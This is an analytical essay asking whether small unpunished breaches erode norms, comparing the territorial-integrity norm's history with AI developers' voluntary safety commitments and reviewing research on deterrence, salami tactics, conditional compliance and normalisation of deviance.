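# Do small unpunished breaches erode norms? The norm against conquest and voluntary AI safety commitments

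## What is the norm against conquest, and what have AI developers promised?

The norm against conquest, which scholars also call the territorial integrity norm, is the rule that states must not take territory from one another by force or the threat of force. A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow. This one took its present form in the decades after 1945, and attempts to conquer a whole country have been very rare since. Smaller seizures have continued, and many have gone unpunished. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that these smaller seizures may damage the norm more than large invasions do, while Dan Altman, Kenneth Schultz and others dispute what the historical record shows.

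A similar question applies to a much newer set of rules. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for severe dangers and hold back those they cannot make safe. Most of these promises began as voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. If small, unpunished breaches weaken rules, such promises seem vulnerable. That claim is disputed, and the norm against conquest offers a much longer record on which to test it.

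### From a right of conquest to a ban

For centuries conquest was a lawful way to acquire land. A state that won a war and kept effective control of the land gained title to it, meaning legal sovereignty. The nineteenth-century American jurist Henry Wheaton observed that almost every nation in Europe had originally acquired its territory by conquest. Critics thought the doctrine plainly unjust. Its defenders answered that it brought wars to an end, because a victor in the wrong would have little reason to sign a peace treaty if title went to the side with the better moral claim.

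Latin American states were the first to oppose conquest strongly. They renounced it among themselves as early as 1810, and at the inter-American conference of 1889–90 every participant except the United States supported a text declaring conquest inadmissible. In Europe, opposition came from ideas about self-determination. When Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine after the Franco-Prussian War, critics objected less to the war than to the transfer of people who had not agreed to it.

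Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant (1920) bound members to respect and preserve one another's territorial integrity against external aggression. But the Covenant still permitted some wars, and lawyers disagreed about whether a state could keep territory it took in a lawful war. The 1928 Pact of Paris (the Kellogg-Briand Pact) outlawed war except in self-defence. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit it with ending conquest, although it contains nothing about territory. Its drafters dropped an early clause that would have banned annexation. The United States partly filled this gap in 1932, when it responded to Japan's aggression in China by announcing that it would not recognise territorial transfers resulting from aggression. It applied the policy to Manchukuo, the nominally independent state that Japan set up in Manchuria. Latin American governments wrote a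 stricter version into the Montevideo Convention in 1933.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Many accounts date the ban on conquest from this article, although it does not settle who owns land after a *lawful* use of force, such as a war of self-defence. Lawyers at the time took that gap seriously. The British jurist Robert Jennings wrote in 1946 that the Allies could lawfully have annexed Germany, and as late as 1954 the UN's International Law Commission drafted a code that condemned annexation only when it resulted from illegal acts.

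The newly independent states of Asia and Africa, together with Latin American governments, closed the gap because their independence meant little without secure borders. Their campaign led to the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. The Declaration bans states from acquiring another state's territory through the threat or use of force, with no exception for lawful wars. Western powers had resisted parts of the text, but they came to guarantee the ban, partly through their alliances. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the UN secretary-general called it the first attempt by one member state to overpower and annex another completely, and a US-led coalition drove Iraq out.

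The ban took about 160 years to grow from a regional promise into a blanket rule, and the states with the most to lose without it pushed hardest for it.

### Seizure, occupation, annexation and recognition

Seizure, occupation, annexation and recognition are distinct, though people often confuse them. A state seizes land when its forces take physical control of it. Holding the land without claiming to own it is occupation, which can be lawful. A state annexes land when it claims legal title to it, and other states then grant or withhold recognition of that claim. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 violated Article 2(4), and its claims to have acquired Ukrainian territory also violated the ban on annexation. Japan seized Manchuria but never formally annexed it, instead presenting the new state as the work of local people.

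The distinctions affect what counts as a punishment. The 1970 Declaration forbids states to recognise a forcible acquisition "as legal". Syria objected to those two words during the drafting because it wanted governments to refuse to acknowledge even the fact of control, but states of the global North would not accept the broader duty. A government may therefore deal with an occupier as the power in control while denying that it owns the territory. A seizure can therefore go unpunished for decades without other states ever accepting it as legal. The distinctions also affect counts of cases, because a list of seizures will include some in which nobody claimed title.

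### The promises of AI developers

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), begins with red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They promised to give users ways to tell when sound or images come from AI, and to report publicly what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments, which are looser, are to research risks to society and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate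 change.

It is easy to tell whether a company has published a report on a new model, but much harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the wording of the commitments so vague in places that they had to devise their own criteria for compliance. They also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments.

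The scope of the commitments also changed. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier. Read literally, this let a company that trailed its rivals keep releasing models that those commitments did not cover. Wang and colleagues record that when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

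The second set of promises is narrower in subject and much more demanding. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the large American developers, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that cannot do so will, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was also to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

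The Seoul signatories acknowledged that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to publish their reasons when that happened. The text thus allows a company to change how it meets its promises. We therefore need to distinguish a *breach*, which is conduct that violates a commitment still in force, from a *revision*, in which a developer changes the text of its own commitment. The distinction matters for the comparison with conquest because no state can revise the ban on annexation by itself.

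A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. The frameworks differ a lot. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine and for halting development in eight.

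Most frameworks centre on the if-then commitment, a promise to add stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes at length, makes such commitments about biological and chemical weapons, for example. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if tests show that it can give a novice, someone with only basic training in a relevant field, meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must also have suitable security controls in place while it develops the model. A model reaches a higher level, Critical, if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. At that level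 the safeguards must be in place during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

A company doesn't have to do anything under such a promise until the condition is met, and the company does most of the judging. It might test too lightly to discover that a model has crossed the threshold, or decide that doubtful safeguards are sufficient. It might also raise the threshold shortly before a model reaches it without breaking the promise, since that would be a revision. The law has begun to limit this freedom. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

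### How to tell that a norm is decaying

Norm decay happens when members of a group stop expecting one another to follow a rule they share. Breaches alone do not show that this has happened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, count a norm as stable while compliance stays comparatively high and people still describe violations as violations. They count it as eroding when breaches become widespread and people also stop calling them breaches.

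In later work the same two scholars measure a norm's robustness through four indicators, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise as compliance, third-party reactions to violations, concordance (acceptance in treaties or in discourse) and implementation (incorporation into institutions). The first two apply easily to companies. The other two need some adjusting for a group whose members write their own rules, since a company can praise a commitment in public while loosening its written terms. The four signs to watch are therefore how often actors break the rule, how others react, how violators justify themselves, and whether the text changes.

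Frequency is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least reliable by itself. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, including the bans on torture and on the use of mercenaries, and concluded that each had been modified or replaced, or had become obsolete. But they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, so a norm could lose most of its force and still count as alive.

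Scholars disagree about which reactions to a violation show that a norm is decaying. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, describes a split between rationalists, who treat a violation without enforcement as a sign of decay, and constructivists, who look for a violation that nobody condemns. If a border seizure drew loud protests but no sanctions, a rationalist would count it as evidence of decay and a constructivist would not. Impunity means that the violator faces no consequence serious enough to make it regret the breach. This is closer to the rationalist idea, and it is compatible with a great deal of condemnation.

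The way violators justify a breach can also help show whether a norm is weakening. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann separate disputes over a norm's *application* (does the rule cover this case?) from disputes over its *validity* (should there be such a rule?). India disputed application when it defended its 1961 takeover of Goa. Its diplomats did not defend conquest but told the Security Council that there could be no question of aggression, because Portugal was itself holding the territory by an illegal conquest. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that norms tend to stay robust through arguments about application, provided the arguments do not become permanent, and tend to weaken once challengers attack the core claim, as happened with the ban on whaling. An AI company disputes application when it argues that a particular model falls below its threshold.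 The norm's defenders should worry more if a company argues that no developer should bind itself while its rivals race ahead, because that argument disputes the norm's validity.

Changing a rule's text can narrow or abolish it. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, studied six cases and concluded that the outcome depends first on whether the challengers are stronger than the defenders. If the challengers are stronger, a precise norm tends to die when its surroundings are changing, because nobody can stretch its wording to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a smaller scope. AI commitments are often vague and their surroundings change from month to month, so they don't fit either pattern well. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, but that count doesn't show whether the promises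 have weakened, because a new version can tighten a promise as easily as loosen it.

The four signs can move in different directions, which is the main reason for keeping them separate. In Lesch's history of the torture ban, the UN Committee against Torture found that Israel and the United States had both violated the prohibition with interrogation techniques they used against terrorism suspects. In 2008, after disputes with both governments, the committee issued a general comment that reaffirmed the ban as absolute, so the written rule became firmer despite the violations. Conversely, a company that loosens its framework before a release may comply fully with the weaker rule.

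### Two hypotheses about small breaches

Whether a breach is small depends on how far it is from the core of the rule. The norm against conquest mainly protects a state's existence and most of its territory, so seizing an uninhabited islet is a small breach. For AI developers, the core is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot bring its severe risks below the threshold. Publishing a safety report a few weeks late is a smaller breach than breaking that promise.

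The hypothesis of *small-to-large erosion* is that unpunished small breaches make later and larger breaches more likely. If it is right, breaches should grow in number or size after early ones go unpunished, reactions should soften, and violators should make fewer excuses or begin to attack the rule itself. A stricter test is whether breaches that drew a serious penalty lead to fewer later ones than breaches that did not. Without that difference, growth over time might have another cause that increases small and large breaches alike, such as a shift in power among states or fiercer competition among companies.

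The rival hypothesis is the *tolerated margin*. Small breaches continue at a steady level while the core of the rule holds, because the group tolerates some cheating at the edges but still responds severely to anything near the centre. Breaches that moved towards the core over the years would count against this hypothesis, as would a violation of the core that drew as little response as one at the edge. The hypothesis predicts a long run of small, unpunished breaches, so finding one is not evidence against it.

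Both hypotheses therefore fit a record with many small breaches, and we can tell them apart only by what happens afterwards. Even a large breach does not settle the question by its size alone, because a government strong enough to ignore the rule might invade a neighbour whether or not anyone had ever gone unpunished for taking an islet.

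## How could small unpunished breaches weaken a rule?

An unpunished breach can lead to a larger one only if it changes something for whoever is next tempted to break the rule. It might lower the penalty they expect, make a response less worthwhile for those who would have to respond, or change what everyone regards as normal. Social scientists have mostly studied these mechanisms separately, in experiments on drivers, students and people in the street. Such experiments can show that a mechanism operates in individuals. The same mechanism might explain what governments and companies do, but the experiments don't establish that.

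### Learning that punishment is unlikely

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an actor 7 units of whatever it values, and that punishment takes away 10. The actor then gains on average by breaking the rule whenever the chance of punishment is below 0.7. It doesn't know the true chance and has to judge it from past cases. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a Beta distribution, which works like a running tally of punished and unpunished breaches. An actor whose belief is Beta(9,1) is as confident as if it had seen nine breaches punished and one go unpunished. It puts the chance of punishment at 0.9, so a breach would bring it 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2 units on average, and it complies.

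Each further unpunished breach adds one to the second number. After five, the belief is Beta(9,6) and the expected probability of punishment is 9/15, or 0.6. The expected payoff from a breach is now 7 − 6 = +1, so the actor violates the rule. Three breaches would have been enough, since 9/13 is just under the break-even probability of 0.7. The five breaches must have been someone else's or had less at stake, because an actor with the original belief would not have risked a breach with this much at stake.

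The result depends heavily on how firm the initial belief was. Beta(90,10) also gives a probability of 0.9, but five unpunished breaches lower it only to 0.86, and 29 are needed to bring it below 0.7. Other things being equal, a new rule is therefore much easier to unlearn than one with a long record of enforcement.

The result fails if actors treat small breaches as a separate class from large ones. An alliance that ignores the loss of an islet may still fight for a capital city, and a government that knows this will not treat inaction over the islet as evidence of how the alliance would respond to an attack on a capital. Actors may instead treat an unpunished small breach as partial evidence about large ones. With the numbers above, five small breaches then change the actor's behaviour only if each counts for more than 4/7 as much evidence as a large one.

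Some of the best evidence on whether people lump small and large breaches together comes from speed cameras. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) followed more than a million cars through camera zones in a suburb of Prague. The police ticketed only cars travelling at least 14 km/h over the limit, a cutoff drivers did not know about. Dušek and Traxler compared cars just above the cutoff with cars just below it, which differed in little except whether they got a ticket. A ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%, and the change was still there two years later. Repeat offenders paid no higher fines or insurance premiums, so the ticket must have worked by changing what drivers believed.

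Most drivers slowed to below the speed limit itself rather than to just under the cutoff, giving up even the minor speeding that the police had been ignoring. They treated all speeding as one class. But a group of repeat offenders slowed only a little after a first ticket and behaved more like people working out where the cutoff lay. If states resemble ordinary drivers, the erosion hypothesis gains some support. But the states that seize land may be more like the repeat offenders, who have a stronger interest in finding out exactly what they can get away with.

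Kaila found a shorter-lived effect among drivers in Finland. Fines that were 200 euros larger reduced reoffending by 20% over the following six months, but the effect had gone after a year. The two results can be reconciled because the Finnish comparison is between a larger fine and a smaller one, whereas the Czech comparison is between a ticket and no ticket. Dušek and Traxler also found little extra effect when fines rose from $40 to $85. Whether a penalty comes at all seems to matter more than its size, which suggests that a modest but reliable response to small breaches could be quite effective.

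These studies measure the effects of punishment, whereas the erosion hypothesis concerns breaches that go unpunished. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix whom researchers interviewed over seven years. Those who got away with offences came to think arrest less likely. *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) uses the same interviews to estimate that an arrest raised an offender's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with committing the same crime and escaping arrest. Experienced offenders adjusted less, as people with firm beliefs should. Lessons about one kind of breach also carried over to another, since an arrest for an aggressive crime raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money,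 though perhaps by a smaller amount.

Among the same young people, Loughran and colleagues found no link between perceived risk and offending when the perceived risk was below about 30%. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell steeply. If offending also rises in this pattern when perceived risk falls, unpunished breaches do most harm to a rule whose enforcement once seemed nearly certain, and hardly any to a rule that nobody expected to be enforced. However, the finding is a correlation in self-reported crime among teenagers with serious convictions.

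### Salami tactics

Actors who use salami tactics take a series of gains, each too small to provoke a response. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and at no point does he do anything different enough from the moment before to justify a row. Schelling concluded that nobody can define a commitment in exact detail, so there is always some level of trespass below which it does not operate, and usually nobody is sure where that level is. A challenger can test it with an incident that looks accidental, apologising if the other side objects and gaining a precedent if it doesn't.

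The defender in this story need not be confused or forgetful. The political scientist Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, shows why a clear-headed defender might let each slice go. His model has two moves. One state carries out a fait accompli, meaning that it seizes something without a prior demand and leaves its rival to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival accepts whenever

r > v(i + x)

where r is the cost of retaliating, v is the probability that retaliation reverses the seizure, i is the loss from this seizure, and x is the further loss the rival expects if it gives way.

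Suppose an aggressor plans to take four slices, each worth 3 to the defender, and the defender would lose 10 by retaliating. Assume that responding to the first slice would certainly save all four. A defender who knew the plan would respond, because the four slices together are worth 12. If the defender is unsure and puts the probability of the other three slices following at *q*, its expected loss from doing nothing is 3 + 9*q*. This is greater than 10 only when *q* is above 7/9, or about 78%. A defender who is 75% sure that the other three will follow will therefore rationally do nothing, and will probably lose all four slices.

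The defender's position gets worse once the first slice has gone for good, because only 9 remains to save and retaliation still means losing 10. Even a defender who is now certain about the plan has no reason to act. The result also depends on whether retaliation would succeed. If it has only an 80% chance of working, its expected benefit is at most 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which is less than 10, so it is never worthwhile, however sure the defender is of what comes next.

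An aggressor can improve its odds by convincing its rival that retaliation would be too damaging, that the seizure is final, and that the latest slice is the last. Maass finds all of this in the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts, then annexed the area around Baton Rouge in 1810 and took Mobile in 1813. When irregulars under another of his agents seized Amelia Island in 1812, he disowned them but told the governor of Georgia not to make them give the land back. Andrew Jackson captured nearly all the remaining Spanish forts in 1818, supposedly without authority. Spain was already losing its colonies in South America and was too weak to fight a war, so in 1819 it ceded Florida in return for a firm border further west. American leaders expected to violate that border eventually.

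The model also covers an aggressor who expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. Suppose seizing land brings gains of 3 now and 9 later, with a 20% chance that retaliation reverses all of them. The aggressor also loses 1 in carrying out the seizure and a certain 5 in penalties. Its expected gains are 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and its losses are 6, so it seizes the land. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea along these lines. For the erosion hypothesis, this still counts as impunity, because the violator is penalized but doesn't regret the breach.

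Maass chose his two cases, Florida and Russia's moves against Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the conditions of his model, so they illustrate how salami tactics work but can't be used to estimate how often those tactics succeed. Florida is also a poor example of norm erosion, since conquest was lawful at the time and Spain gave way out of weakness.

The tactic can work without weakening anybody's belief in a rule. Each slice has to stay below the threshold at which the victim would fight, so the aggressor has no reason to take larger slices unless that threshold rises. An aggressor that loses track of the threshold risks a sudden and disproportionate reaction, as the Soviet Union discovered when it put missiles in Cuba. Schelling thought a defender could exploit this risk by gaining a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. Maass prefers defences that prevent the seizure, because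 a threat to go to war afterwards over something minor is hard to believe.

### Breaking a rule because others do

A breach by one actor can also encourage breaches by others who have no quarrel with its victim. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join in before that person does.

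If ten actors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the actor with threshold 0 breaks the rule unprompted. That breach is enough for the actor with threshold 1 to follow, their two breaches are enough for the next, and soon all ten have broken the rule. If the second actor's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first actor would still break the rule, but nobody would follow, because everyone else needs at least two breaches first. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer who saw the two outcomes might conclude that only one group respected the rule, even though the groups are almost identical.

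Granovetter thought that thresholds partly reflect the risk of arrest, which falls as a riot grows, but his model has no separate term for punishment. The physicist Crokidakis adds one in *The propensity for disobedience* (2026), and by changing one other assumption he gets something like each of the two rival hypotheses. In his first version, disapproval of violators and the credit for complying both fade as violations spread, so each breach makes the next more attractive. With his example values and a 15% chance of punishment, the tipping point is 50%. Breaches die out if fewer than half the population break the rule, and spread to everyone if more than half do. With a 10% chance of punishment, the same formula gives a tipping point of 22%, and when the chance is below 6%, no level of compliance is stable.

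In the second version, rule-breaking becomes *less* rewarding as it spreads, because the harm to everyone accumulates, so the rule need not collapse. Within a narrow range of enforcement, violations settle at a steady middle level, which resembles the tolerated margin. At an 11% chance of punishment, for instance, a quarter of the actors break the rule indefinitely. The model counts violators but doesn't measure the size of their violations, so it cannot show small breaches growing into large ones. It does suggest checking whether one actor's breach raises or lowers the reward for the next.

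Experiments with public goods games test whether people's behaviour depends on what others do. In a typical game, four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does best by keeping their own money and sharing in what the others provide. For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran such a game with 240 students and reshuffled the groups every round. In some rounds, players could punish someone by spending one unit of their own money to take three from that person. Without punishment, contributions fell sharply, and by the final round about three quarters of the players were giving a quarter of their money or less. A similar share gave three quarters or more when punishment was allowed.

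Urs Fischbacher and Gächter then asked why contributions decline, in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2010). They had 140 participants state how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more, and about 23% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than they expected others to give, so contributions would fall even in a group with no free riders. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled the replications in 2018 and found similar proportions, with roughly three in five people conditional cooperators and one in five free riders.

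People can also copy breaches more readily than compliance. Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues tested this in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2022), in which participants repeatedly chose whether to give money to a charity or take money from it after seeing what others had done. Among strangers, participants copied violations but not good behaviour, and compliance eroded quickly. When participants felt some closeness to the people they observed, they copied both, and the erosion stopped. Governments and leading AI companies each form small groups whose members deal with one another for years, so they may be less prone than strangers in a laboratory to copy only the breaches.

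How much an unpunished breach weakens a rule depends largely on whether those who fail to punish it go on to break the rule themselves. In *The norm game*, Kułakowski and Dydejczyk (2018) simulated players on a network and found that a norm collapsed abruptly only if a player who declined to punish a violator became a violator too. Under that assumption, the norm grew weaker as the number of potential punishers increased, because each breach gave more bystanders the chance to fail to punish it. This is a strong assumption, since a government can say nothing about a border seizure on another continent and still respect its own neighbours' borders for decades.

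Erratic punishment may be almost as damaging as none. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) had 320 people from 41 countries play a public goods game. Each unit spent on punishment removed three units from the target on average, but in some groups the amount ranged from zero to six. In the groups with the widest range, the share of players who gave at least eight of their ten units fell from 62% to 31%, and average earnings per round fell from 10.1 to 5.6. Players punished more often than in the ordinary game and spent twice as much on punishing people who had contributed more than they had.

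This seems to conflict with the case for keeping offenders guessing. Schelling recommended it, Dušek and Traxler think the secret cutoff made drivers slow down more, and Loughran and colleagues found that uncertainty about the risk of arrest strengthened deterrence for some crimes. But in the road and crime studies, an authority punishes offenders, who cannot retaliate. In the game, equals punish one another and hold grudges. States have no police force above them, so the game is probably the better guide to how unpredictable enforcement would affect a norm like the one against conquest.

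### Shifting judgement

People may also stop recognizing breaches. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009) by asking participants to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in a jar. The estimators had a reason to exaggerate. Participants accepted inflated estimates more readily when the exaggeration had grown in small steps than when it appeared all at once. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct, which Gino denies, in four other papers. The 2009 paper was not among them, but Harvard's finding is a reason to want independent evidence for the 2009 result.

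*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, provides some evidence that people who cheat in small ways go on to cheat in larger ones. Participants solved problems over three rounds and reported their own scores, which let them lie. For one group, the payment per problem rose gradually from 25 cents to $2.50. Another group could earn nothing by cheating until the last round, when its payment was also $2.50 per problem. In that round, about 60% of the first group cheated, compared with about 30% of the second. Those who had started with small lies had found ways to excuse their cheating.

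Nils Köbis and colleagues found the reverse. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), they gave participants the chance to bribe an official in a bidding game, either straight away or after a smaller favour. Across four experiments, people were more likely to choose serious corruption when the opportunity came abruptly. One explanation is that people must overcome their conscience each time they do wrong, and a single large act requires this only once. So it seems unsafe to assume that gradual steps always make misconduct easier. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that gradual change makes misconduct harder for observers to spot, although that claim relies on Gino and Bazerman.

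The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of shifting judgement in a real organisation. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found gas damage. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and flew again. More damage followed, and each safe return seemed to confirm that some damage was acceptable. In January 1986 NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, over the initial objections of engineers at the company that made the boosters. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

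Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to uncover misconduct, but found that managers had followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk at almost every step, while the standard they used to judge the evidence shifted. People often use the phrase for workers who get into the habit of ignoring rules, which is close to the opposite of what she found. The shift resembles a series of small revisions to an AI commitment more than a series of breaches, and a search for broken rules would have missed it.

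Vaughan studied the O-rings because the shuttle exploded, and many organisations accept anomalies that turn out to be harmless, so this case may make the danger look more common than it is. The investigation into the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found a similar history with foam that broke off the fuel tank, so the pattern was not limited to one group of engineers. In both cases, NASA staff were reviewing their own earlier decisions. Conquest is different because the state that lost the land has a strong reason to keep reminding other states of the breach. A company that assesses its own models against its own safety framework looks much more like NASA.

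### Visible disorder

The idea that small signs of disorder invite worse behaviour goes back to the "broken windows" theory of crime. *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), by Kees Keizer and colleagues, supported it with six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, they attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground, compared with 69% when the walls were covered in graffiti. In another, they left an envelope sticking out of a postbox with a five-euro note visible inside. 13% of passers-by stole it when the area was tidy, 27% when there was graffiti on the postbox, and 25% when there was litter around it.

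In these experiments, unlike in work on conditional compliance, seeing one rule broken led people to break different rules. Graffiti made people more likely to litter and to steal, even though they learned nothing from it about the chance of being punished for theft. Keizer and colleagues concluded that seeing a broken norm weakens people's general wish to behave properly.

The findings have since been criticised. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker, in *Broken Windows, Mediocre Methods, and Substandard Statistics* (2014), objected to the statistical tests and to the fact that the observers who recorded the behaviour knew what the experiment was meant to show. Daniel O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in *Looking Through Broken Windows* (2019) and, after setting aside studies with weak designs, found no consistent evidence that disorder in a neighbourhood makes its residents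 more aggressive. That review concerns lasting effects on residents, so a dirty alley might still affect a passing cyclist for a minute or two. But such a brief effect would do little to explain government decisions, which take months and involve many people, so this is the weakest of the explanations for how small breaches lead to large ones.

### When a breach strengthens the rule

A breach can also strengthen a rule. Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that crime unites people in indignation and so renews their attachment to the rule. The UN Committee against Torture reacted somewhat similarly when it responded to violations by declaring the ban on torture absolute. Because this can happen without the violators suffering, even an unpunished breach can in principle leave a rule stronger than before.

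For *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), Robert Cialdini and colleagues handed leaflets to visitors at an amusement park and varied the amount of litter already on the path. About 18% of visitors dropped the leaflet when the path was clean, about 40% when it was strewn with rubbish, and only about 10% when there was a single piece of litter. The researchers argued that one item on a clean path draws attention to the fact that nobody else has littered. With around sixty people in each condition, the dip from 18% to 10% amounts to a handful of visitors, so it is suggestive at best. If the dip is real, the first breach of a well-kept rule has a different effect from later ones.

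For a breach to strengthen a rule lastingly, indignation usually has to turn into action. In Fehr and Gächter's games, players spent more than twice as much on punishing large shortfalls as on punishing small ones, and those who were fined tended to contribute more afterwards. Outside the laboratory, the link between indignation and action looks weaker. For *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach sent actors to the two largest railway stations in Cologne to drop either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish in front of passengers standing alone. Among the 404 passengers, 15% of those who saw the cup dropped objected, compared with 14% of those who saw the bag dropped. Yet passengers surveyed in the same stations considered the bag worse and thought it deserved a sterner rebuke.

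Fear seems to explain part of the gap. Among people who said the litter would bother them but they would not object, 54% gave fear of retaliation as a reason for the cup and 67% for the bag. In another version of the experiment, the actor dropped some books after littering, so passengers could safely punish her by not helping to pick them up. They did, but again regardless of the size of the offence. 13% helped after she dropped the cup and 12% after she dropped the bag, compared with 43% in earlier work where nobody had littered.

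This result raises a doubt about the tolerated margin, which relies on a much harsher response to breaches near the core of a rule than to those at its edge. If people are afraid of someone who commits a large breach, they may respond no more harshly than they would to a small one. But a bag of litter is still a minor matter, and the passengers were alone, whereas states threatened by a powerful neighbour can form alliances. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that the danger of acting alone is one reason societies develop formal institutions to punish on everyone's behalf.

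### What each mechanism should leave in the record

If one of these mechanisms has been at work among states or companies, it should have left traces that the others would not.

| Mechanism | What should follow a small unpunished breach | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | More breaches by any actor that saw the outcome, and fewer after breaches that drew a penalty | Punished and unpunished breaches have the same sequel |
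| Salami tactics | The same actor returns to the same victim, with each step below the level that would provoke a response | Most violators stop after one gain |
| Conditional compliance | Breaches spread to new actors, perhaps suddenly | The same few actors account for nearly all breaches |
| Shifting judgement | Acts that once drew protest pass without comment, and written standards loosen | Protests stay as strong for similar acts |
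| Visible disorder | Breaches of other, unrelated rules increase | Breaches stay within one rule |
| Strengthening | Condemnation, firmer wording or new defences, and then fewer breaches | Nobody responds, or the response fades while breaches continue |

Salami tactics are the hardest to connect with the erosion of a norm. A run of small seizures by one state against one neighbour may show only that the neighbour is weak, and breaches everywhere else may still stay within a tolerated margin. If breaches grew larger or spread to states with no part in the original dispute, that would be much better evidence that the rule had weakened. Learning and conditional compliance can both produce that spread, but punishment should affect it differently in each case. If actors are learning about enforcement, a visible punishment should stop the spread even when the violator keeps its gains. If they are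 copying one another, punishment should help only to the extent that it reduces the number of breaches they see.

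## Why does Tanisha Fazal think small annexations are the greater danger?

Before she wrote about small annexations, Tanisha Fazal studied countries that lose their independence altogether. In her book *State Death* (2007), she defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. As Fazal wrote in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently at one time or another. Countries between two rivals were in particular danger. Such deaths have been rare since 1945, and she gives the norm against conquest much of the credit, though she thinks nuclear weapons and growing trade also helped.

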